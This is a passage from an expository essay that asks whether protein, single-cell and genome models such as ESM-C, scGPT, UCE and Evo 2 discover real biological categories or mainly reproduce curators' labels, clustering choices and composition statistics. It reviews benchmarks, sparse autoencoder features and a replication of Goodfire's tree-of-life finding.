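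The same limitation affects *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, by Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025). According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* (2025), they used Claude to compare features with each protein's known function, family and location in the cell. The features most often matched families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. This may reflect what the model encodes, but it may also reflect which annotations are plentiful. In the InterProt preprint, *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found generic features in ESM-2 as well as many that respond strongly only to particular families.

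*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote a description for all 16,384 features in one layer of the largest ESM-C model. The descriptions include 3,096 of structural motifs, 2,984 of binding sites and 2,254 of domains. An agent asked to describe a feature can nearly always write something, whereas Simon and Zou required a minimum score against a fixed list of concepts, so the result does not show that recovery rose from under 20% to 100%.

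The number of features is also a human choice. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* reports 16,384 features that organise protein biology at every level of complexity, a number the researchers set when they chose the autoencoder's size. They trained others with as few as 8,192 features and as many as 131,072. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a small autoencoder might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a large one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. All of these groupings could be real, just as mammals and bats are both real groups, but the method does not single out one of them as the level at which nature is divided.

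Some researchers build more structure into the autoencoder. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses nested sets of features to form a hierarchy, so it is unsurprising that the results contain one. *ProtSAE* goes further and uses biological annotations during training. This may give cleaner features, but their agreement with those annotations is no longer evidence of what the protein model learned without them.

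Experiments that intervene on a feature or compare it with laboratory measurements depend less on the names curators use. Collagen has glycine at every third position, and Simon and Zou found three features that follow this pattern. When they strengthened one of these features at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect at a distance. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined how mutations weakened features that matched curators' annotations, such as "ATP binding site". The more positions at which a mutation weakened these features, the more function the protein lost in laboratory assays, even though the assay results were not used in training.

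### Stored statistics or general rules

Almost everyone agrees that these models contain information about families, but sceptics doubt that they contain much else. In the sceptics' view, a protein model is roughly a huge collection of the single-family models described above, plus a way to recognise which one applies. It would then match families because its training data consist of families, without having learned anything general about how proteins fold or work.

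Zhang and colleagues (2024) found direct support for this in ESM-2. They hid most of a protein, leaving visible only short stretches around two positions that touch. The model could often still predict the contact, which suggests that it detects a pair of motifs and uses a stored association between them, much as direct coupling analysis would. Simon and Zou accept that protein models mainly store patterns of coevolution, but say it is unclear what proportion of the models' features is devoted to memorised motifs rather than other kinds of computation.

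If a model has learned general rules of function, its embeddings should also help distinguish subtypes within a family. Rosset, Weigt and Zamponi (2026), in *From Scarce Functional Labels to Label-Aware Generation in Homologous Protein Families*, tested this on four families. Their main example was a set of about 800,000 bacterial signalling proteins with eight subtypes. They fitted a simple classifier to 100 labelled proteins, using as input ESM-2 embeddings, the aligned amino-acid sequences, or the output of a small network trained only on that family.

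When test proteins could share up to 70% of their sequence with a training protein, all three inputs gave a score of about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the limit at 40%, the small network scored best, at about 0.84, and ESM-2 did not consistently beat even the raw letters. Much of the apparent skill at the 70% limit had come from having close relatives of the test proteins in the training set. The comparison slightly favours the small network, which had seen the test sequences without their labels, and ESM-2 scored higher on one of the other families. But the raw letters had no such advantage, and a model trained on tens of millions of proteins should have beaten them easily if it had learned transferable rules about function.

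The mix of species in the databases adds another distortion, because researchers have concentrated on sequencing humans, laboratory animals, crops and certain microbes. Ding and Steinhardt (2024) found that protein models assign systematically higher probabilities to sequences from some species, whatever the protein, and traced much of this to unequal representation in the training data. The choice of organisms to sequence therefore partly determines what counts as a typical member of a family. Grouping similar sequences before training reduces the imbalance, but the cut-off varies. Biohub used 70% identity for ESM-C, whereas the cut-off for ESM-2 was 50%. Biohub also chose to draw 64% of ESM-C's early training data from metagenomes, DNA samples taken directly from environments such as soil and seawater, and to cut that share to 37.5% for the last third of training.

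Defenders of the models reply that the models generalise to relatives that simple sequence comparison misses. HHalign has no knowledge of structure, but its score on superfamilies shows that it can find many of these relatives by comparing family profiles. The starting premise of *In the twilight zone of protein sequence homology*, that finding them from sequence alone requires knowledge of structure, is therefore too strong. ESM-2's lead over HMMER on hard-to-align proteins was also too small to settle whether the defenders are right.

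A feature that spans families with no common ancestor would be stronger evidence, because no single family's statistics could produce it. ESM-C may have one. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of Biohub's 2026 preprint, describes a feature that responds to the nucleophilic elbow, a sharp turn that holds the reactive amino acid of certain enzymes in place. This turn evolved independently many times. The feature responded to it in 75 of 99 enzymes, across 25 overall shapes. Neurohive also reports that comparing proteins by their features finds enzymes with the same function better than sequence or structure searches do, especially below 40% sequence identity.

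This is the best case so far that a protein model has found a category which ancestry does not explain. It is not yet conclusive, because the elbow usually comes with a sequence pattern that has small amino acids two places before and two places after the reactive one. A feature could respond to that pattern without representing the elbow. Researchers could check this with proteins that contain the pattern but do not form an elbow. If the feature does not activate on them, it is tracking the shape.

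## Cells: cell types that were themselves drawn by clustering

Most cell type labels come from gene-activity data, the same kind of data that single-cell models learn from, and clustering programs usually set the boundaries between types. A model that matches the labels may therefore only be reproducing an earlier clustering. Pfam families have a similar weakness, but Pfam's curators at least begin with proteins they know to be related. Although the shared data should make cell type labels easier to match, self-supervised models of cells have done less well than their reputation suggests. In several benchmarks, the best-known ones did no better than much simpler methods, and the models that most clearly did best had been trained on cell type labels.

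### How a cell gets its label

Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genome, but they use different genes. A cell that uses a gene copies it into RNA, so researchers can measure the gene's activity by counting RNA molecules. For a human cell this gives a list of counts for some 20,000 genes, most of them zero. Open Problems' *All benchmarks*, a site that compares single-cell methods, describes the common route from counts to labels as "cluster-then-annotate". It usually goes like this:

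1. The analyst divides each cell's counts by their total, so that cells with more captured RNA don't look different for that reason alone, and takes logarithms.
2. The analyst keeps the genes that vary most between cells, often 2,000 of them.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the 2,000 values to about 50. It finds the direction along which the cells vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on, and records each cell's position along each direction.
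4. A program links every cell to its nearest neighbours, typically 15, and divides the network into densely linked groups.
5. The analyst names each group by its marker genes, which are genes known to be active in a particular type. A group with high CD3E becomes "T cells", and one with high MS4A1 becomes "B cells".

The fourth step has a setting that controls how many types come out. Leiden, a widely used clustering program, typically searches for the grouping that maximises

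$$\sum_c \left( e_c - \gamma\, \frac{K_c^2}{4m} \right)$$

where $e_c$ is the number of links inside group $c$, $K_c$ is the number of link ends attached to its cells, and $m$ is the number of links in the network. The fraction is roughly the number of internal links that chance would produce, and $\gamma$ is the resolution. Merging two groups $A$ and $B$ raises the total only if more than $\gamma K_A K_B / 2m$ links run between them.

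Suppose a network has 7,500 links, two groups have 3,000 link ends each, and 450 links run between the groups. The threshold for merging the groups is then $600\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the resolution. With the same cells, the program merges the groups into one type at a resolution of 0.5, where the threshold is 300, but keeps them as two types at a resolution of 1, where it is 600.

The fifth step, naming the groups, draws on outside knowledge, since immunologists could tell T cells from B cells long before single-cell sequencing. But it mainly labels existing groups, and analysts merge or split only some of them when the markers suggest it. *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*, a review, calls manual naming subjective and slow. Newer studies often copy labels from an annotated reference data set instead, so they also inherit the reference's boundaries.

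### When the answer key is another clustering

A model that predicts hidden genes has to learn which genes rise and fall together, and PCA's leading directions also consist of such genes. If both methods keep the same main patterns, clusters from one will resemble clusters from the other, whether or not they match real divisions between cells.

The test in *GAHIB* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example of the problem. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct each cell's counts and scored it on 53 data sets from cancers and developing tissues. For labels, they ran Leiden at a resolution of 1 on a neighbour network built from PCA. They then divided the model's embeddings into the same number of clusters and measured how well these agreed with the labels. But the model also takes in a neighbour network built from PCA, so its input and the labels are constructed in mostly the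 same way.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the Leiden labels a proxy rather than biological truth, and they use the few data sets with better labels to check for circularity. Only three of the 53 data sets had curated cell types or lineages, and 47 had no curated labels. On the curated data, the embeddings matched known lineages in muscle but did worse than scVI on fine subtypes of T cell. scVI is a smaller network that analysts train from scratch on each data set to model its counts.

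Labels can also favour the method that helped to make them. *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands* (Wang, Leskovec and Regev, 2025) compared methods on a fetal lung atlas, using a new measure of whether related cell types stay close together. A program called BBKNN came first, which the researchers attribute to its use in combining and annotating the atlas data.

### Self-supervised models against older methods

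Geneformer and scGPT, two of the best-known single-cell models, are transformers trained to predict hidden genes. Geneformer was trained on 27 million human cells and scGPT on 33 million. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives each gene with its activity sorted into one of 50 bins.

Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested the two models' embeddings on five data sets without further training. They compared them with scVI, a program called Harmony, and the 2,000 most variable genes used without any model. On a combined score for how well cell types separate, both models did worse overall than all three alternatives, though scGPT beat them on one set of 12,000 blood cells. Parts of the test data had been in the models' training sets, which should have helped, but neither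 model consistently did better on data it had seen. The researchers fitted scVI and Harmony to each test set, though without labels, which gave those two an advantage that the variable genes did not have.

Much of the trouble came from batch effects, which are differences between groups of cells processed separately. Differences between laboratories or machines can change the measured activity of thousands of genes at once. On pancreas cells from five sources, Geneformer's embeddings clustered by source and kept little information about cell type. scGPT separated some cell types but still grouped cells mainly by source. Across the data sets, batch explained a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original counts. Training does not push a self-supervised model to discard these differences, because information about which machine produced a cell's data helps predict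 the cell's hidden genes. Harmony, by contrast, receives each cell's batch label and shifts the PCA coordinates until the batches overlap.

Kedzierska and colleagues also tested an untrained scGPT. The three trained versions had higher median scores, so training added information about cell types, and the gain was clear on the blood cells. More training data did not always help, since a version trained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells slightly outscored the one trained on 33 million cells from many tissues, even on tissues other than blood.

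The results may be weak because predicting hidden genes is a poor way to learn about whole cells, or because the models never learned to do it well. Kedzierska and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted roughly the same average value for every gene, and its errors were larger than those from guessing the mean. The cell embedding improved its predictions only slightly. These failures therefore don't show that a model that predicted genes accurately would also miss cell types.

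Later benchmarks covered more models and reached similar conclusions. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, tested 13 models on 13 data sets, six of them published too late for any of the models to have trained on. Their baseline, which used PCA to reduce 2,000 variable genes to 50 numbers, ranked second overall, behind the model SCimilarity. In one stomach data set with 20 cell types, PCA reached an ARI of 0.65, compared with 0.68 for SCimilarity and about 0.57 for the best of the other models.

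*Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models remove batch effects while keeping biological differences. Harmony did best, and scGPT beat it on only two of 11 data sets. On average, none of the large models improved on the raw data. The results for individual models differ from those of Hou and colleagues. Liu and colleagues placed CellFM in the top three in a ranking that also covered ease of use and tasks with further training, but Hou and colleagues found it of little use without such training.

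The PCA baseline of Hou and colleagues is almost the same as steps two and three of the labelling recipe. If annotators used PCA to define the types, PCA has an advantage in recovering them and could score higher than a model that describes cells better. So these benchmarks don't prove that PCA is better at finding real types. They do undermine the claim that self-supervised models find them, because when a model agrees with the labels less well than PCA does, there is no sign that it has found anything beyond what the annotators' own method already contained.

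### The winners trained on labels

*Scalable querying of human cell atlases via a foundational model reveals commonalities* (Heimberg, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) describes SCimilarity, a model that learned partly from cell-type labels and so is not self-supervised. Its training set was 7.9 million cells that the original researchers had annotated with standard names. Much of the training used triplets made up of an anchor cell, a cell of the same type from a different study, and a cell of a different type. The model learned to place the first two closer together than the first and third. It also learned to reconstruct each cell's gene activity, which needs no labels. Cells grouped better by type when Heimberg and colleagues gave the triplets more weight, but the embeddings kept more of the differences between cells of one type when reconstruction had more weight.

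The one model that ranked above PCA had therefore learned the categories from people, so its score does not count as recovery here. However, labels from one group of laboratories helped to sort cells from others, so annotators must be applying the names to similar patterns of gene activity. This is evidence that cell types are consistent, but not that a model would find them without labels.

scCello, the model that Yuan and colleagues built, also trained on labels. It used them in two ways, to group cells of one type and to arrange the types according to the Cell Ontology, a standard hierarchy of cell types. The researchers trained the same network without labels as well, which makes this an unusually direct test. The table gives the average of NMI, ARI and a silhouette score. The last column is the mean over two data sets of cell types that were absent from scCello's training data.

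| Method | Trained on labels? | Types in scCello's training data | Types absent from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable genes | No | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| scVI | No | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| scCello's network, hidden genes only | No | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| UCE | No | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| scCello | Yes | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Without labels, the network scores about the same as scVI. Adding labels raises its score by 0.20 on cell types from the training data but by only 0.05 on new types. The data sets differ in difficulty, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but most of the improvement seems to come from learning particular categories rather than from a better general description of cells.

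Training on cell type labels can raise these scores while making the embeddings worse at representing how cell types relate to each other. Wang and colleagues built Islander, a small three-layer network trained directly on each atlas's cell type labels. On the standard measures, it outscored 13 other methods, including PCA, scVI, scGPT and Geneformer. But it split a continuous range of fibroblasts (cells that build connective tissue) into separate clusters whose positions were largely arbitrary. Across three training runs, the five nearest neighbours of one kind of fibroblast included as many as 14 different cell types in total.

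### Results in the models' favour

The strongest case for self-supervised learning in this field is Universal Cell Embedding (UCE). Rosen, Roohani and colleagues (*Universal Cell Embeddings*, 2023) trained it on 36 million cells from eight species, without labels because labels may be wrong or biased and can distort an embedding. UCE represents each gene by ESM-2's embedding of the protein it codes for, so it can process cells from species it wasn't trained on. During training, the researchers hid a fifth of each cell's active genes, and the model had to classify genes as active or inactive.

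UCE was tested on Tabula Sapiens v2, an expert-annotated collection of 581,430 human cells that was unpublished at the time and so could not have been in any model's pretraining data. UCE scored 13.9% higher overall than Geneformer, the next best of the models used without further training, and slightly higher than scVI, which was trained on the data set itself. The table above shows a similarly small lead over scVI. In the benchmark by Hou and colleagues, however, UCE ranked below PCA.

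Rosen and colleagues also looked at macrophages, immune cells that swallow microbes and debris and whose gene activity varies considerably between tissues. They averaged the embeddings of macrophages in each of 73 human tissues. For 53 of the tissues (73%), the nearest cell-type average from any other tissue was also that of macrophages. This is better evidence than a high clustering score, because a model could easily have grouped cells by tissue instead. But annotators in every tissue identified macrophages by much the same marker genes, which UCE can also use, so the test needs a baseline. If averages of the raw gene activity gave a similar figure, the result would not be due to UCE's training.

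Pretrained models also help when labels are scarce. Hou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one labelled cell from each of five cell types, then used it to classify the remaining cells. With measured gene activity as input, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Embeddings from five of the models, including UCE and scGPT, did consistently better. With five labelled cells per type, gene activity alone reached 88%, and on a liver data set it matched the best models. On that data set, using a pretrained model helped about as much as having four extra labels per type. The baseline was also weaker than necessary, because the researchers ruled out PCA on the grounds that there were so few labelled cells. PCA needs no labels, so they could have fitted it to the unlabelled cells.

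Newer models use even more data. *TranscriptFormer* was trained on 112 million cells from 12 species, and *Stack*, a January 2026 model trained by hiding genes across whole sets of cells, used 149 million. It is unclear whether more data helps. Liu and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of training data and performance, but each comparison included at most seven models, so they could have missed one.

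*AI给细胞生物学研究开“外挂”* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how TranscriptFormer grouped sponge cells in a way that conflicts with the names people gave them. Sponges have no neurons, but they have "neuroid" cells, named for a supposed likeness to neurons. The model placed these near gland cells from frogs, which suggests a role in digestion. The cells it placed nearest to the neurons of worms and frogs were choanocytes, which most people would not have guessed from the name. A model that only reproduced earlier labels would not have produced these placements. They are predictions about what the cells do, and biologists could test them without using gene activity.

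Other developers have moved further toward supervision. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Guo and Henao, 2026) describes scOntoFM, a model trained to place cell types at distances that follow the Cell Ontology. It scores especially well without further training, but people supplied the hierarchy in its embeddings.

### Labels hidden in the scoring

A model trained without labels can still score higher because of them if researchers use the labels to choose the clustering resolution. Suppose a sample contains 40 helper T cells, 20 killer T cells and 40 B cells. The model places the B cells far from the rest and the two kinds of T cell slightly apart. At a low resolution, Leiden clustering finds two clusters, T and B. At a higher resolution, it finds all three types.

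| Clusters found | ARI against "T, B" | ARI against "helper T, killer T, B" |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Three | 0.68 | 1.00 |

A researcher who tries both resolutions and keeps the better one will report a perfect score whether the annotators labeled two types or three. The embedding contains both groupings, but the score can't show that the model found two types, or three, because the researcher picked the resolution that matched the labels.

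This way of choosing the resolution is common. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner and colleagues, 2022) set out the tests that much of the field now uses. Its software clusters the cells at a range of resolutions and keeps the result with the highest NMI against the labels. The *Open World Knowledge* study similarly kept the best of 20 clusterings. Comparisons between methods can still be fair if every method gets this treatment, but the absolute scores overstate what someone working on a new tissue would get, because they would have no labels to choose with.

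Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, used less label information, adjusting the resolution only until the number of clusters equalled the number of labelled types. Even that number is a human choice, as Sun, Biharie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond benchmarking*, found with methods that divide tissue into regions. Annotators of one mouse brain had marked the whole isocortex as a single region. When the methods were set to produce 11 regions, the same number as the annotators had marked, some split the isocortex into its real layers and scored lower as a result. When set to produce seven or nine, they scored better but could no longer separate the thalamus from the hypothalamus.

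How finely the annotators divided the cells also affects which model appears to work. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best ARI was 0.87 on the wall of the aorta, where the labels were broad types such as muscle cells and immune cells, and 0.47 on closely related states of a single immune cell type. These were different tissues, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. Wang and colleagues kept the cells and embeddings the same and changed only the labels. Islander, which had come first on the finest labels, scored 0.523 on broader ones, below PCA at 0.557 and scVI at 0.701. Heimberg and colleagues point out that the level of detail in labels varies arbitrarily between studies, so one study's "T cell" may be another's "CD4+ T cell". They left such pairs out of SCimilarity's training.

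### Testing the cell types themselves

A clustering program will divide almost any data if the resolution is high enough, so one option when labels are in doubt is to test whether the clusters behind them are more than noise. Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023) built such a test in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*. For each proposed split, they fit a statistical model in which all the cells belong to one population, simulate new cells from it and cluster those cells too. They accept the split only if the two real groups are further apart than the groups in nearly all the simulations. The test rejected some of the clusters in published atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellum.

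A benchmark could drop the rejected types before scoring any model. But passing the test doesn't show that a type is discrete, because the test rules out only one particular model of a single population, and a long continuous gradient might not fit that model either. The test also uses only gene activity, so it can't show that a division matters for anything else about the cell.

The simplest way to get cell-type labels that don't depend on clustering RNA data is to sort the cells before sequencing them. Antibodies attach to particular proteins on a cell's surface, and a machine or magnetic beads pull out the cells they attach to, so each cell has a label before anyone measures its RNA. Duò, Robinson and Soneson (2018), in *A systematic performance evaluation of clustering methods for single-cell RNA-seq data*, made test sets by mixing blood cells sorted in this way. Clustering programs generally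 did well on a mixture of four types and less well on a mixture of eight that included several similar kinds of T cell. The broad types are therefore not just a product of clustering RNA, though the finer ones are harder to find without the antibodies.

Other methods count surface proteins and RNA in the same cell. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated analysis of multimodal single-cell data*, found that the two measurements do not always group cells the same way. In one set of blood cells, helper and killer T cells partly blended together by RNA but separated clearly by protein. Some dendritic cells, which alert other immune cells to infection, formed their own group by RNA but mixed with other types by protein. Neither measurement alone separates all the types. The two are also not fully independent, because cells make surface proteins from RNA.

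Labels based on how tissue looks depend less directly on RNA. Hou and colleagues tested models on 12 samples of human brain. Sun and colleagues explain that annotators had marked the layers in these samples from stained images, with some help from marker genes. PCA scored highest, with an ARI of 0.19, and the best model scored 0.18. Since the labels came largely from images, PCA's success elsewhere can't be due only to its part in making the labels. But no method did well, and the test was hard because each measured spot contained several cells, the layers differ only slightly in gene activity, and the models had trained on single cells.

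The most informative comparison so far uses Patch-seq, which takes three measurements from one neuron. A researcher presses a fine glass pipette against the cell, records how it responds to electric current, fills it with a dye that reveals its shape, and draws out its RNA for sequencing. Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2021) did this for more than 1,300 neurons in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*. They used the RNA to assign each neuron to a type from an existing atlas, whose types had been defined by clustering. They then checked whether neurons of different types also differed in shape and electrical behaviour.

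Scala and colleagues conclude that neurons form a hierarchy of distinct families with continuous variation within them. Broad families, such as neurons that express the gene Pvalb and those that express Vip, hardly overlapped in shape or electrical behaviour. Within a family, there was often no clear boundary between types, and types with similar RNA had similar shapes and electrical responses. Because three kinds of measurement agreed on this variation, it was real, but it was graded, as it is in the calls of some animals.

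A model that recovers the neuron families has matched divisions that evidence other than gene activity also supports. But a model that recovers the fine types may only have reproduced an earlier clustering program's divisions of a continuum, and a model that represented the continuum accurately could score worse. Patch-seq data would allow a fairer test that needs no type labels. Researchers could check whether the distance between the embeddings of two neurons in the same family predicts how much they differ in shape and electrical response, and whether it predicts this better than distance in PCA.

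## Genomes: the tree of life and the simpler statistics that track it

Biologists classify species by descent, which produces a branching tree instead of a list of types. In August 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, reported that the distances between bacteria in the embeddings of Evo 2, a DNA model, closely follow this tree. The embeddings therefore contain information about which bacteria are related, but it is less certain that they represent descent. Simpler statistics, such as the proportions of the four DNA letters, also differ between lineages, and a model could track relatedness through those alone.

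### What Evo 2 learned from

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, preprint February 2025, revised version in *Nature* 2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained to predict each letter from the letters before it. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, and a smaller one has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion.

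Most of Evo 2's training data, 6.98 trillion letters, came from 15,032 genomes of eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Another 357 billion came from 113,379 genomes of bacteria and archaea, which have no nucleus. For safety, the researchers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Evo 2's predictions did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in human viruses, so its abilities depend heavily on which organisms are in its training data.

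Brixi and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model received up to 8,192 letters at a time, with extra weight on regions around genes. In midtraining, they gradually raised this limit to a million letters and used mostly whole genomes.

They then worked with Goodfire to train a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer of the smaller model. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, this layer had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection. Several features match the structure of eukaryotic genes, in which the cell keeps some stretches (exons) in the final RNA message and cuts out others (introns). One feature responds to introns, another to the first letters of an exon, and another to its last letter. These features also picked out exons in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data, although elephant genomes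 probably were.

Brixi and colleagues write that Evo 2 learned such basic features of genes without seeing any annotations of the sequences. The model wasn't trained to predict annotations, but the researchers used them to prepare some of the training text. About 9% of the pretraining mix was messenger RNA with the introns already removed. For another 9%, the researchers cut out each annotated exon with 32 letters on either side and joined the pieces with a marker character. The marker therefore usually sat 32 letters from an annotated exon boundary.

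Training on joined exons and windows around genes probably helped Evo 2 only a little. A version trained on whole genomes instead scored 0.791 at identifying mutations that disrupt the removal of introns, compared with 0.826 for the standard version (0.5 is chance). Cells recognise exon boundaries partly by local sequence, so a model can find the same signals in unmarked DNA. The preprint's abstract describes Evo 2 as learning its features "autonomously", but the abstract of the journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), omits that word.

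Another feature shows how a model can match a category by tracking something that usually accompanies it. The feature responds to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's own, and to CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA between copies of a repeated sequence. When Brixi and colleagues scrambled the viral pieces, the feature still responded. When they replaced the repeats with sequences that differed from one another, the response pattern disappeared. Inside these arrays, then, the feature tracks the repeated layout around the viral DNA rather than the DNA itself.

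### How Goodfire found the tree

The reference tree came from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), whose curators infer it from 120 proteins that nearly all bacteria share. Researchers conventionally infer a tree by aligning the sequences, modeling how amino acids replace one another, and searching for the tree that best satisfies a stated criterion, as Alibutud and Kumar describe in *Multiple versus pairwise sequence alignments for protein phylogenetics using foundation models*. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches on the path between them, which reflects how many amino acids have changed. Like Evo 2's input, the tree comes from sequences, but it uses only a small part of each genome, so it is more independent of that input than most cell type labels are of gene activity.

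*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), which reports an attempt to replicate Goodfire's work, describes the original method. Goodfire took more than 2,400 bacterial species and sampled stretches of 4,000 letters from each genome until they covered about 5% of it. They ran each stretch through Evo 2 and averaged the layer 24 embeddings over the last 2,000 letters, so that the model always had some context. They then averaged the results across each species' stretches to get one point per species.

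Straight-line distance can understate how far apart points are along a curved surface. The ends of a semicircle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the curve. Goodfire therefore linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through these links. The correlation between path length and distance on the tree was 0.78.

Direct distances also did well, with a rank correlation of 0.80. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.78, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, because a rank correlation measures only whether the order of the pairs agrees. But direct distances evidently put the pairs in roughly the right order, and following the surface may help mainly by making the relationship straighter.

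Goodfire obtained a much higher figure, 0.98, by fitting a flat subspace. They trained a linear map to reduce each embedding to a few numbers (ten in the replication) so that the angles between species matched their distances on the tree. They tested the map on whole branches, containing about 20% of the species, that they had left out of the fitting. The map could not have scored well there by memorising species, so the embeddings must contain a lot of information about relatedness that a linear map can extract.

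The fitted map is still a kind of linear probe, because it was trained to match the tree. The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of how Evo 2 arranges species on its own. Any claim about that arrangement depends on the 0.78 and the 0.80, and even these used some taxonomy. Goodfire chose layer 24 because probes trained to predict taxonomic groups worked best there.

Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) concludes that the geometry inside a network can mirror the structure of the world, and it lists the tree of life as one case. This conclusion is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

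### A weaker replication

In October 2025 a small team at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, spent four and a half days trying to reproduce the result with one graphics processor. They used 2,458 bacterial species and followed Goodfire's description as closely as they could.

| Measure | Goodfire | ARENA team |
|---|---|---|
| Direct distance (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Distance along the surface | 0.78 | 0.379 |
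| Distance in the fitted subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The team believes it reproduced the finding qualitatively, but not at the same strength, and thinks the difference most likely comes from how it selected and processed the data. It took its species from three files of Evo 2's training data, which may have covered the tree of life unevenly. Sparse coverage would also make the network of neighbours less reliable. Goodfire did not specify which species it used or how it trained the linear map, so the team had to guess.

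The gap is already large in the top row of the table, which uses direct distance, with no network of neighbours or fitted map. The main cause must therefore be the choice of species or the embeddings themselves. The team may have sampled too little DNA. They report five samples per genome, which is 20,000 letters if each was 4,000 long. A typical bacterial genome has around 4 million letters, so covering 5% of it would take about 50 samples. With only five, each species' average would be much noisier.

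The team also notes that their 0.504 is not directly comparable with Goodfire's 0.98, because they scored the map on the same species they had fitted it to. But doing so would normally raise the score, which makes the gap harder to explain. A hurried project with several unexplained differences is weak evidence that Goodfire was wrong, but it shows that the result is sensitive to details that Goodfire's account left out.

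### Tracking relatedness without descent

GC content, the share of a genome's letters that are G or C, is the simplest statistic that could stand in for descent. Close relatives usually have similar values. Across species, it ranges from below 20% to above 70%, partly because lineages differ in which mutations are common.

A model that predicts the next letter of a genome can lower its loss by estimating GC content. Giving all four letters equal probability results in an average loss of 1.39 nats per letter. In a genome with 70% GC, using the actual proportions reduces that to 1.30. The gain is small, but it is available at every position and requires no information about ancestry.

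A finer statistic is the count of each *k*-mer, a run of *k* DNA letters. GCC, for example, contains the 2-mers GC and CC. *Investigating DNA words and their distributions across the tree of life* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2025) examined *k*-mers in more than 225,000 genome assemblies. How well standard statistical laws described the counts depended partly on GC content and genome size, so the three statistics share some information.

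Word counts do not always reflect ancestry. In the invented example below, a close relative of the first species has inherited most of the same letters in the same places, but mutations have replaced several Gs and Cs. The unrelated species resembles the first only in composition.

| Species | Sequence | GC content | Positions matching the first | 2-mers shared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
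| First | GCCGCGACGC | 90% | – | – |
| Close relative | GCTGAGACAT | 50% | 6 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Unrelated | ACGCGGCGCA | 80% | 2 of 10 | 7 of 9 |

A method that counts words would pair the first species with the unrelated one. Something similar happens in nature. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, is a fairly close relative of *E. coli*, but its GC content is about 26%, compared with 51% for *E. coli*.

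Such cases are exceptions, and word counts usually track species well. Even a self-organising map, a simple neural network that places similar inputs near each other on a grid and needs no labels, tends to put pieces of DNA from the same species together when given only their word counts. *CAKR* (2025) describes a method that builds whole trees from a representation of four-letter words, without aligning any sequences, and reports accurate results on a range of genomic data sets.

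Brixi and colleagues also used *k*-mers to draw a map of Evo 2's training genomes. They counted words of one to six letters in each genome, multiplied the counts by two for archaea and by three for eukaryotes to separate the domains of life better, and then reduced the counts to two dimensions. They meant the map only to illustrate the data, but some of the separation it shows comes from the domain labels.

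Goodfire's averaging makes the problem worse in one respect. It combines unrelated stretches of the genome, which cancels the features particular to each gene and leaves those constant across the genome, including GC content and *k*-mer frequencies. The sampling does prevent embeddings from being close just because the model saw nearly identical sequences, since two genomes sampled at 5% will rarely contribute the same genes. Goodfire also included an analysis intended to separate relatedness from sequence similarity, but critics reply that it does not rule out these genome-wide statistics as the explanation.

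The most direct control would be to repeat the procedure with *k*-mer counts in place of embeddings, using the same stretches of DNA, a linear map of the same size and the same held-out branches. If the counts also scored about 0.98, the result would not depend on anything Evo 2 had learned beyond composition. The ARENA team reports no such baseline. In *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, Wu (2026) found that Evo 2's embeddings correspond closely to those of GenomeOcean, a separately trained model, but this agreement does not settle the matter because both models could be tracking composition.

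### Distances and branching

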